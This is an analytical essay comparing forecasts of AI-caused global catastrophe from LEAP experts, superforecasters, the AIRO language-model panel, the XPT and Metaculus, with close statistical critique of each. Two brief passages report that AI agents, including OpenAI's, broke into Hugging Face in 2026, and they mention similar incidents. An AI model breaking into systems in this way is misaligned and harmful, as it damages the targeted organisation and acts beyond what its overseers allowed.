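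The type of expert made almost no difference to forecasts of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress. The XPT had found something similar with its AI benchmarks. But experts who agree about progress may still disagree about danger, and Field's survey found large differences between professions on that question.

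LEAP asked about danger directly in its ninth survey, known as Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts' median forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity were:

| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute says that moving from slow to rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. This is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the risk for 2030 rises more than twelvefold.

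The median expert thought that even if AI overtook humans at nearly everything by 2030, there was a 90% chance of getting to 2100 without an AI catastrophe on this scale. Some experts expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one could happen. Others thought rapid progress would leave too little time for that.

The median expert gave a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Subtracting the 5% for AI leaves about 5% for all other causes this century. With rapid progress, the figures are 15% for any cause and 10% for AI, which again leaves 5%. The institute's summary doesn't include an any-cause figure for slow progress, but the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk in that scenario to AI. Since the figure for AI is 2%, the total would be nearly 7%, with about 5% from other causes. This calculation is rough because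 medians don't combine exactly, but it suggests that most experts think AI adds to a fairly constant risk from war, disease and other dangers, and that very few expect it to prevent enough of those disasters to make up for the ones it causes.

LEAP's 5% forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 for the same death threshold and deadline. LEAP's respondents had seen four more years of news, but they were also recruited differently. The XPT mostly took experts who volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP looked for prominent people in each field.

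The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no median for superforecasters or the public on any of these 10% questions, so it doesn't show whether the large gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT still exists.

### Why 23% wasn't a probability

Readers might try to check LEAP's table by taking a weighted average of the scenarios. An early LEAP report seemed to supply the weights. In the November 2025 version, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

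LEAP's organisers can't directly measure whether progress has been "rapid", so they plan to let the panel decide in December 2030. They asked each expert to predict what percentage of panelists will then choose each scenario as the closest match. An answer of 23% is therefore an expected share of the vote, which can differ from the probability that the scenario happens. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that she will win the election.

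The same answer can reflect very different beliefs. Suppose three forecasters all answer 23% for the rapid scenario, which competes with a slow and a moderate one:

- Ines is certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Since the other 77% must divide between two options, at least one of those will get more votes, so she sees no chance of "rapid" coming first.
- Jonas expects the whole panel to agree, and thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". For him, the expected share and the probability happen to be equal.
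- Mei thinks there is a two-thirds chance of a close contest that "rapid" wins with 34.5% of the vote, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. Two-thirds of 34.5% is 23%, but she thinks "rapid" will probably come first.

A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake in the comments, along with a smaller one. The post had also omitted that the scenarios only had to be the closest match, so experts appeared to give a 23% chance to everything in the rapid scenario coming true. That scenario includes AI writing prize-worthy novels and independently developing new cures for cancer, and the world could be closest to it without all of this happening. The blogger titotal raised the issue with the institute and published a full explanation.

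The institute corrected the report and the post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary below the post still says that experts gave that scenario a 23% chance.

The correction doesn't affect the catastrophe forecasts in Wave 9, which were ordinary probabilities. But it means nobody can use the 23% and 28% to check whether the experts' overall forecast fits their forecasts for each scenario.

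### Superforecasters expect more small disasters

Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public, which reverses the usual order.

The question's threshold of 50 deaths is easier to reach than its financial threshold. At AIRO's exchange rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to about $110 million, roughly 1/900 of the financial threshold. One failure in a hospital network or one badly aimed military strike could cause that many deaths. Respondents most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050,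 will happen by 2035.

The gap between 62% and 70% is small, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't say whether it is statistically significant. Still, superforecasters seem to expect AI to do serious damage at least as often as the experts do, so it is hard to attribute their low estimates of extinction to not taking AI seriously. If they still think a catastrophe is much less likely, they must believe that the damage will nearly always stop well short of killing 10% of humanity. That would match the nuclear study, in which superforecasters gave a crisis a far lower chance of becoming a catastrophe than experts did.

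Members of the public were more worried than the experts about nuclear war, but they gave the smaller AI disaster little more than half the experts' probability. They also expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons in LEAP's first three surveys, which may be why they see less danger from AI.

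## Language models as a forecasting panel

Three months after LEAP's ninth survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the four language models in AIRO very similar questions. The models' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with the experts' 2%.

Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, came from OpenAI. The other two, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, came from Anthropic. AIRO's rule of one model per family therefore still let two companies supply the whole panel. These were the medians on 10 September 2026, beside those of LEAP's experts:

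| Global catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Any cause, by 2030 | 1.1% | | |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% | 2.0 |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% | 1.9 |

Most of the disagreement between the models and the experts is about AI. Subtracting each group's AI forecast from its forecast for any cause leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts by 2050, and 6.7% and 5% by 2100. The models' AI forecasts are slightly higher than the ones the experts gave when they assumed rapid AI progress, which were 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

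The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the gap. AIRO's question requires AI to be the "proximate cause", while the Forecasting Research Institute calls LEAP's catastrophe "AI-related". A war that AI helped to start might be AI-related without AI being its proximate cause, which should make AIRO's figures lower. But the difference may not matter, since the institute also describes LEAP's question as covering catastrophes "directly caused by AI".

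The dates could matter more. Over the summer, language models took part in what Harford calls an "unsettling" hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Experts might also have given higher forecasts if the institute had asked them in September.

AIRO also has forecasts for the next 12 months, of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.04% for one from any cause. Dividing the added risk between deadlines by the number of years gives a rough yearly risk for each period:

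| Period | AI (points a year) | Other causes (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The AI column makes sense if AI becomes more dangerous until mid-century and people then learn to control it. The other column is harder to defend, because the yearly risk from war, disease and everything else rises sixfold after one year and then halves. A low figure for the first year is reasonable, since a pandemic that began next summer would hardly have time to kill a tenth of humanity by September. Subtracting medians also adds some noise. But the models may have produced a plausible number for each deadline without accounting for the others, as people often do.

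### A median of four

The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must average 6% and both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models were fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them. The mean of all four was 5.25%.

AIRO's panel changes as companies release more capable models. Suppose the middle two forecasts were 5.5% and 6.5%. Replacing one model could then have these effects:

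| Change | Forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5% | 6% |
| A model that gives 1.5% replaces Astra | 1.5%, 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% | 3.5% |
| A model that gives 7.5% replaces Opus 5 | 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5%, 7.5% | 7% |

The release of one new model could nearly halve AIRO's headline forecast even if nothing else had changed, whereas adding one expert to LEAP's panel of several hundred would barely affect its forecast. Anyone using AIRO to follow a trend should therefore look at each model's own forecasts, which the institute also reports.

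A change of this kind may already have happened. In a column published on 23 September, Harford gives AIRO's forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, although the figure for any cause is still 8.5%. AIRO runs every week, so the lower figure could be a later reading or a mistake. A drop of a little over two percentage points in the forecast of one of the middle two models would have been enough to produce it.

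### Forecasts that assume a higher capability score

AIRO's models also forecast how AI progress would change the risk. Each model first predicts the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, a level with a 25% chance of being exceeded according to that prediction. Under this assumption, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

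Multiplying the headline forecast of 0.47% by that factor gives about 0.67%. The 75th percentile is the middle of the faster half of progress outcomes, so if 0.67% roughly represents the risk in that half, the slower half must average about 0.27% to keep the overall forecast at 0.47%. The models' forecast risk would then be about two and a half times as high in the faster half as in the slower half.

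It's tempting to conclude that raising the score would raise the risk by 42%, but a conditional forecast doesn't say that. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to spend the next few years racing each other or being careful. Racing carries a 0.80% risk of catastrophe by 2030 and caution a 0.14% risk, whatever the capability score turns out to be. The overall risk is then 0.47%. Now suppose that racing produces a high score 80% of the time and caution 20% of the time. Anyone who sees a high score should think there is an 80% chance that the companies are racing, so

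P(catastrophe | high score) = 0.8 × 0.80% + 0.2 × 0.14% = 0.67%.

That is 1.42 times the overall risk, although in this example the score itself has no effect on the danger. Holding the score down while the companies kept racing would not reduce the danger. The bias can also run the other way. A war that cut off the supply of chips would lower the score while making the world more dangerous, which would hide some of the harm from faster progress.

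A causal estimate would have to hold such background conditions fixed. Astral Codex Ten, which spoke to staff at the institute, explains that a model could in principle do this by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for a model. The institute is testing models' causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game that lets researchers reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

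Even the ordinary conditional forecasts may be poor. When the institute tested models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones, and the staff thought they were still behind top superforecasters. The staff had also found that asking a model to adopt the view that powerful AI will arrive soon just raises its answers to all questions about AI, with little reasoning about the consequences. This effect could partly explain the 1.42.

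### Parity with superforecasters on short-range questions

The main argument for taking AIRO seriously comes from ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best models. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, trailed the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as they are would trail by at least as much 41% of the time by chance (p = 0.41).

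A high p-value shows only that the test found no clear difference, and the institute is careful not to claim more. Its superforecasters last forecast for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, even though teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute's own caveats support this criticism of the old baseline.

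Another objection is that the test gives forecasters a lot of help. For questions from prediction platforms, they see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

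Those baseline models had no access to news. AIRO's models search the web, so they should score better than 51.5 without seeing a market price. But markets can't produce a trustworthy price for a catastrophe in 2100.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours.

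Luck matters a lot in a contest this short. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the AI from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third in the spring Cup but was 40th partway through the summer one. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, nonetheless compares such results to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had won by about 20 points. This is good evidence that the best AI systems now roughly match top humans on short-range questions.

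AIRO's models differ from those systems. Cassi's system uses several models and a multi-stage process for finding and filtering evidence. AIRO gives general-purpose models a simpler set of research tools and selects them for overall ability, not for their forecasting record. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, estimates that adding good forecasting software to a model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself. At the current pace of model progress, that advantage may soon matter less than the difference between a question that resolves in four months and one that resolves in 2100.

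The Forecasting Research Institute says only that parity gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be state of the art. On AIRO's project page, the institute calls automated forecasting a "promising supplement" to asking people.

### Do four models count as four forecasters?

AIRO's forecasts are close to those the AI experts gave earlier in the XPT. According to Hadshar, the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. AIRO's are 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. The XPT superforecasters' medians were far lower, at 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. The same institute ran both projects and used almost the same definition of catastrophe. AIRO's models can also find the XPT's results online, if the results weren't already in their training data.

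The models could have arrived at similar numbers by reading the same arguments as the experts, without copying the XPT, and Opus 5's forecast for 2050 was less than a third of the XPT experts' median. But if the models did rely on the XPT, their agreement with its experts is not new evidence that the experts were right.

A much larger study suggests that models do repeat published opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The models had no web access. The question has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, so the answers should be higher than AIRO's. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the AI researchers who answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. The models mentioned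 experts, surveys or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models. The newer models may assess the risk better, or they may have trained on more of the same text. The study has some evidence that the models weren't only copying that text, because more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Differences in how companies train their cheap and expensive models could also produce this pattern.

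Shared errors limit how much a panel gains from having more members. If every pair of forecasters' errors has a correlation of r, averaging n of them reduces random error as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, chosen only for illustration, four models are worth about 1.2 independent ones and 241 models are worth about 1.25. Nobody knows the true correlation for forecasts of catastrophe. Human experts share errors too, since they read one another's work, but LEAP's panel at least draws on several professions and many employers.

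Some companies that build AI forecasters deliberately mix models with different weaknesses. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the British startup Mantic combined models from Google, OpenAI and xAI with one it had trained further in an experimental ensemble. AIRO selected its models by capability score, which left out Google and xAI at launch. Still, Anthropic's two models gave probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2050 that differed at least threefold, so models from the same developer don't necessarily give similar answers.

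Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and seeing whether their answers change. An easier check is already possible because AIRO's models list the main sources behind each forecast. Researchers could count how often those sources are human forecasts of the same event, and test whether the models that cite them give answers closer to the human medians.

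## How the forecasts have moved since 2022

In October 2022 the XPT's AI experts gave a median 0.35% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030. In mid-2026 LEAP's experts gave 0.3%, with only about half as much time left before the deadline. If each forecast's risk is spread evenly over the years it covers, the implied yearly risk rose by about half. Most of LEAP's experts were not on the XPT's panel, so the difference may partly reflect who was asked.

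### Who gave the second answer

When the same people answer the same question twice, any change comes from them, though they may have answered carelessly rather than learned something new. On Metaculus, the question stays the same but the users change, so a higher forecast can mean that existing users changed their minds or that the new users are more worried. When two studies recruit separate panels, their results can also differ because of how each study chose its experts and worded its question.

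Few studies have followed the same participants for long. The XPT ran for four months and the 2023 debate study for eight weeks, so they can show how argument affected participants' forecasts, but not how the same people would have responded to four years of progress in AI.

### What a closer deadline should do

Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to happen at any time, at a constant yearly rate h. Divide the t years left before the deadline into n equal pieces. The chance of getting through one piece is about 1 − ht/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ht) as the pieces get smaller. The forecast should therefore be

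P(catastrophe before the deadline) = 1 − exp(−ht).

For small risks, the probability of a catastrophe before a fixed date is almost exactly h × t, where h is the yearly risk and t is the number of years left. If the yearly risk stays constant, a forecast should therefore halve once half the time has passed without a catastrophe. A forecaster who keeps giving the same number is in effect raising their estimate of the yearly risk.

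The XPT's forecasters made their last updates about 8.2 years before the end of 2030, and LEAP's experts answered about 4.6 years before it. Solving for h gives

XPT experts: h = −ln(1 − 0.0035) / 8.17 ≈ 0.043% a year

LEAP experts: h = −ln(1 − 0.0030) / 4.58 ≈ 0.066% a year.

At the XPT's yearly rate, the forecast should have dropped to 0.20% by mid-2026. LEAP's 0.3% is half as high again.

This result depends heavily on assuming constant risk, which the XPT's experts didn't do. They gave 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, or about 0.04 percentage points a year until 2030 and 0.23 points a year after that. A risk that starts at zero and grows steadily fits their answers better. The cumulative risk would then grow with the square of the time, so 0.35% by 2030 would become about 4% by 2050. Less than a fifth of the risk before 2031 would have fallen in the first three and a half years, so the forecast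 should have dropped only to 0.28%. LEAP's 0.3% would then be practically no change.

Metaculus users expect the danger to come much earlier in the century. In late 2025, 164 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of April 2036 for an AI catastrophe, assuming that one happens this century, and a one-in-four chance that it would come before mid-September 2029. Metaculus' other forecasts imply a 9% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If "catastrophe" means the same thing in both sets of forecasts, together they imply about a 2% chance of one before late 2029, roughly seven times what LEAP's experts gave for a slightly later deadline. Under the same assumption, the 9% should roughly halve if April 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, whereas with a constant yearly risk it would fall only to about 8%.

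### Experts down, superforecasters up

The institute's summary of LEAP's ninth survey left out the superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe, but insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives them. The third column of this table shows what each XPT forecast should have become by mid-2026 if the yearly risk had been constant and nobody had changed their mind:

| AI-caused catastrophe | XPT, October 2022 | Expected by mid-2026 | LEAP, mid-2026 |
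|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.20% | 0.3% |
| Experts, by 2050 | 5% | 4.4% | 2% |
| Experts, by 2100 | 12% | 11.5% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.64% | 0.88% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters is much smaller in LEAP (2026) than it was in the XPT (2022). For 2100, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from 5.6 to 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of that narrowing comes from the drop in the experts' median. For 2030, the ratio fell from 35 to 3, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose tenfold.

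Their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive show a similar pattern. In the XPT, experts expected an advanced AI system in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in LEAP's eighth survey, the median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definitions differ, so the exact dates aren't comparable, but superforecasters no longer give later dates than experts.

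The drop from 12% to 5% is weak evidence that AI experts became less concerned. The two studies recruited differently, and the 12% is the median of only 30 people. Even if those 30 had been a random sample of AI experts, the true median could plausibly have been anywhere between their 10th and 21st ranked answers. Who was recruited could matter even more. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts in the XPT gave a median of 3% for the same catastrophe. If the XPT had recruited only people like them, comparing it with LEAP would show a rise from 3% to 5%.

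People who work on existential risk don't seem to have become less concerned. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The concerned group in the 2023 debate study, many of them from the same field, started at 25% and finished at 20%. The 2023 figures were for a narrower outcome, so the comparison doesn't show that concern rose either.

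A real fall in concern would also be surprising, given how fast AI has progressed since 2022. According to insider.gr, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their forecasts when LEAP asked them to assume rapid progress, so the progress since 2022 should have raised their forecasts. Some experts may have gained confidence in regulation or safety research, but comparing two medians can't show whether they did.

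The superforecasters' figures are easier to compare because both studies recruited from the same fairly small community. But LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, while the XPT had 88 answering its AI questions, so at least 28 of the earlier group did not take part in LEAP. The increases for 2050 and 2100 are small enough that this change in membership alone could explain them. The tenfold rise for 2030 is harder to explain this way, although it is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

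### Metaculus: a doubling, then a large swing

The longest detailed series on Metaculus comes from the Ragnarök questions, which cover both catastrophe and near-extinction. These are the forecasts weighted by track record, for events by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe, June 2022 | Catastrophe, September 2023 | Near-extinction, June 2022 | Near-extinction, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
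| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Bioengineered pathogens | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% | | |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 1.52% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Any of these, if independent | 9.3% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Metaculus users' estimate of the risk from AI doubled in fifteen months, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It seems to have risen in stages, since the XPT's organisers quoted an intermediate Metaculus figure of 3.99% after the tournament. The estimated chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near-extinction hardly changed (51% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, dividing one column by the other), so users mainly came to think that a catastrophe was more likely.

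Users forecast how likely each cause is to be responsible for an assumed catastrophe, so a larger share for AI leaves less for everything else. The fall in the pathogen forecast may therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous people thought biotechnology was. New users with a particular interest in AI could also have produced the whole pattern, but an influx of generally anxious users would not explain it, because the forecasts for pathogens and climate change fell.

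The last row of the table needed recalculating. The summary published with these figures still gives the near-extinction total from June 2022, and its 17% for any catastrophe fits neither date. If the causes are independent, the formula is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₇),

and the September 2023 forecasts give 12.2% and 3.6%.

The new catastrophe total is 12.16% to two decimal places. MichaelDickens gave the same figure as the near-extinction risk according to Metaculus' Community Prediction, alongside 3.66% according to the weighted prediction. This could be a coincidence, but it looks more like a mix-up. If it was, the two figures differ threefold because one is for catastrophe and the other is for near-extinction, not because of how Metaculus combined the forecasts.

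The Community Prediction for a catastrophe from any cause has risen too, from 24% in May 2021 to 30% around October 2024. It then reached 35% on Tamay's question, when 368 people had answered and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 15% to 50%. If the risk had been constant, the original 24% should have fallen to about 23% by late 2025.

Forecasts with few participants can swing much further. One Ragnarök question asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of people. Saved copies of its page show these figures:

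| People who had forecast | Community Prediction |
|---|---|
| 226 | 68% |
| 230 | 57% |
| 241 | 45% |
| 299 | 26% |

The number of forecasters is a better guide to the order of these copies than their archive dates, because an archive can save an out-of-date version of a page. Sorting by archive date would put the 45% before the 68% and the 57%, so the forecast would appear to rise and then fall instead of falling steadily.

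Four new forecasters could hardly have moved the figure from 68% to 57% by themselves. Metaculus also showed a mean, which fell from 60.0% with 226 forecasters to 55.5% with 230. If all four newcomers had answered zero and everyone counted equally, the mean would have fallen only to 59.0%. Either some earlier forecasters also lowered their forecasts, or the site's extra weight for recent forecasts gave a few people a large influence.

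The wide disagreement makes such jumps easier. When Metaculus showed 45%, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 13% to 86%. If a crowd is split evenly between 13% and 86%, one person changing sides can move the median most of the way from one to the other.

This swing had a large effect on the forecast for near-extinction. Around October 2024, users gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe and a 37% chance that AI would be the cause, which together with the 68% imply a 7.5% risk of near-extinction through AI. A year later the three figures were 35%, 30% and 26%, which imply 2.7%. On a logarithmic scale, about 95% of that fall comes from the severity question. The implied chance of an AI catastrophe only went from 11.1% to 10.5%, though a reader who saw only the near-extinction figure might think users had become much less worried about one.

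### The same panelists, nine months apart

LEAP has so far repeated one question about AI's long-run effects. In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

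The Forecasting Research Institute compared 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys, and reported the public separately:

| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because both columns cover the same experts and superforecasters, the rise can't come from sceptics leaving the panel or enthusiasts joining it. The gap between the two groups also fell from 0.36 to 0.17, because the experts raised their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs by more. This narrowing is better evidence of convergence than any comparison of the XPT with LEAP.

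The full panel's answers are the better guide to what the whole panel now thinks, since the matched group leaves out about a third of LEAP's 399 experts and superforecasters. In spring 2026 the average expert on the full panel gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. But if some of the least impressed panelists had stopped answering, the full panel's average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

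About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The institute reports that the share of matched experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which seems larger than the change in the average. An expert who had given 36% to level 7 and 34% to level 8 would join that 53% by moving just two percentage points from level 7 to level 8.

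The scale measures importance, and an important technology could be mostly good. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The matched comparison therefore shows that panelists expect AI to matter more than they expected in 2025, but not that they think it is more likely to kill people.

### After the summer of 2026

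LEAP's catastrophe survey closed about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so its forecasts don't take into account that attack or the similar incidents that other companies disclosed afterwards. AIRO's forecasts came later, but the institute launched it in September, so there is no earlier AIRO figure to compare them with. Harford puts the models' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%. That is below the 6% that the institute reported at the launch but apparently still above the 2% that LEAP's experts gave in the spring. The models' forecast could be higher than the experts' because of the incidents, or just because language models forecast differently from people.

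The estimate that received most attention that month came from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Harford reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's estimate is far above any panel's median, but a single statement doesn't show whether the summer's events had changed his mind. Harford suggests that the remark may have drawn so much attention because it came soon after the Hugging Face attack.

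Some coverage also changed his deadline. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the estimate correctly in the body, but the bullet points at the top give the deadline as "this decade". At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance within ten years means only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by then would require a yearly risk more than twice as high.

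AI as Normal Technology argues that today's estimates of existential risk from AI are no more rigorous than those of 2024, despite their growing influence on public debate. If that is right, a higher forecast shows that people feel more worried but provides very little evidence about whether the danger has grown. The objection applies to every series here, including the matched one. LEAP could still answer a narrower question, whether the summer of 2026 changed informed opinion, by asking the same panelists its catastrophe questions again and comparing each person's two answers.

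## Accuracy on the questions that have resolved

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but most of the forums have also answered shorter-term questions whose outcomes are now known. If one kind of forecaster had a clearly better record on those, that would be some reason to prefer its long-run forecasts too. So far the records don't settle which kind to prefer, because the differences are mostly small and vary by topic, and none of the resolved questions is much like a question about extinction.

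### The first 38 results from the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute counts 172 questions in total, presumably by treating each deadline for the tournament's 59 questions separately.

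Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

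Despite this overall tie, the two groups made different mistakes. Both were too slow on AI, but the superforecasters were slower. These are the probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
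| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single observation, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, you could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

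The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. Forecasters who habitually expect little change would also give extinction a low probability, whether or not it is unlikely.

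Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a reason for caution about using short-range accuracy to judge long-range forecasts, because an algorithm that always predicts "no change" would also be right about human extinction until the day it happened.

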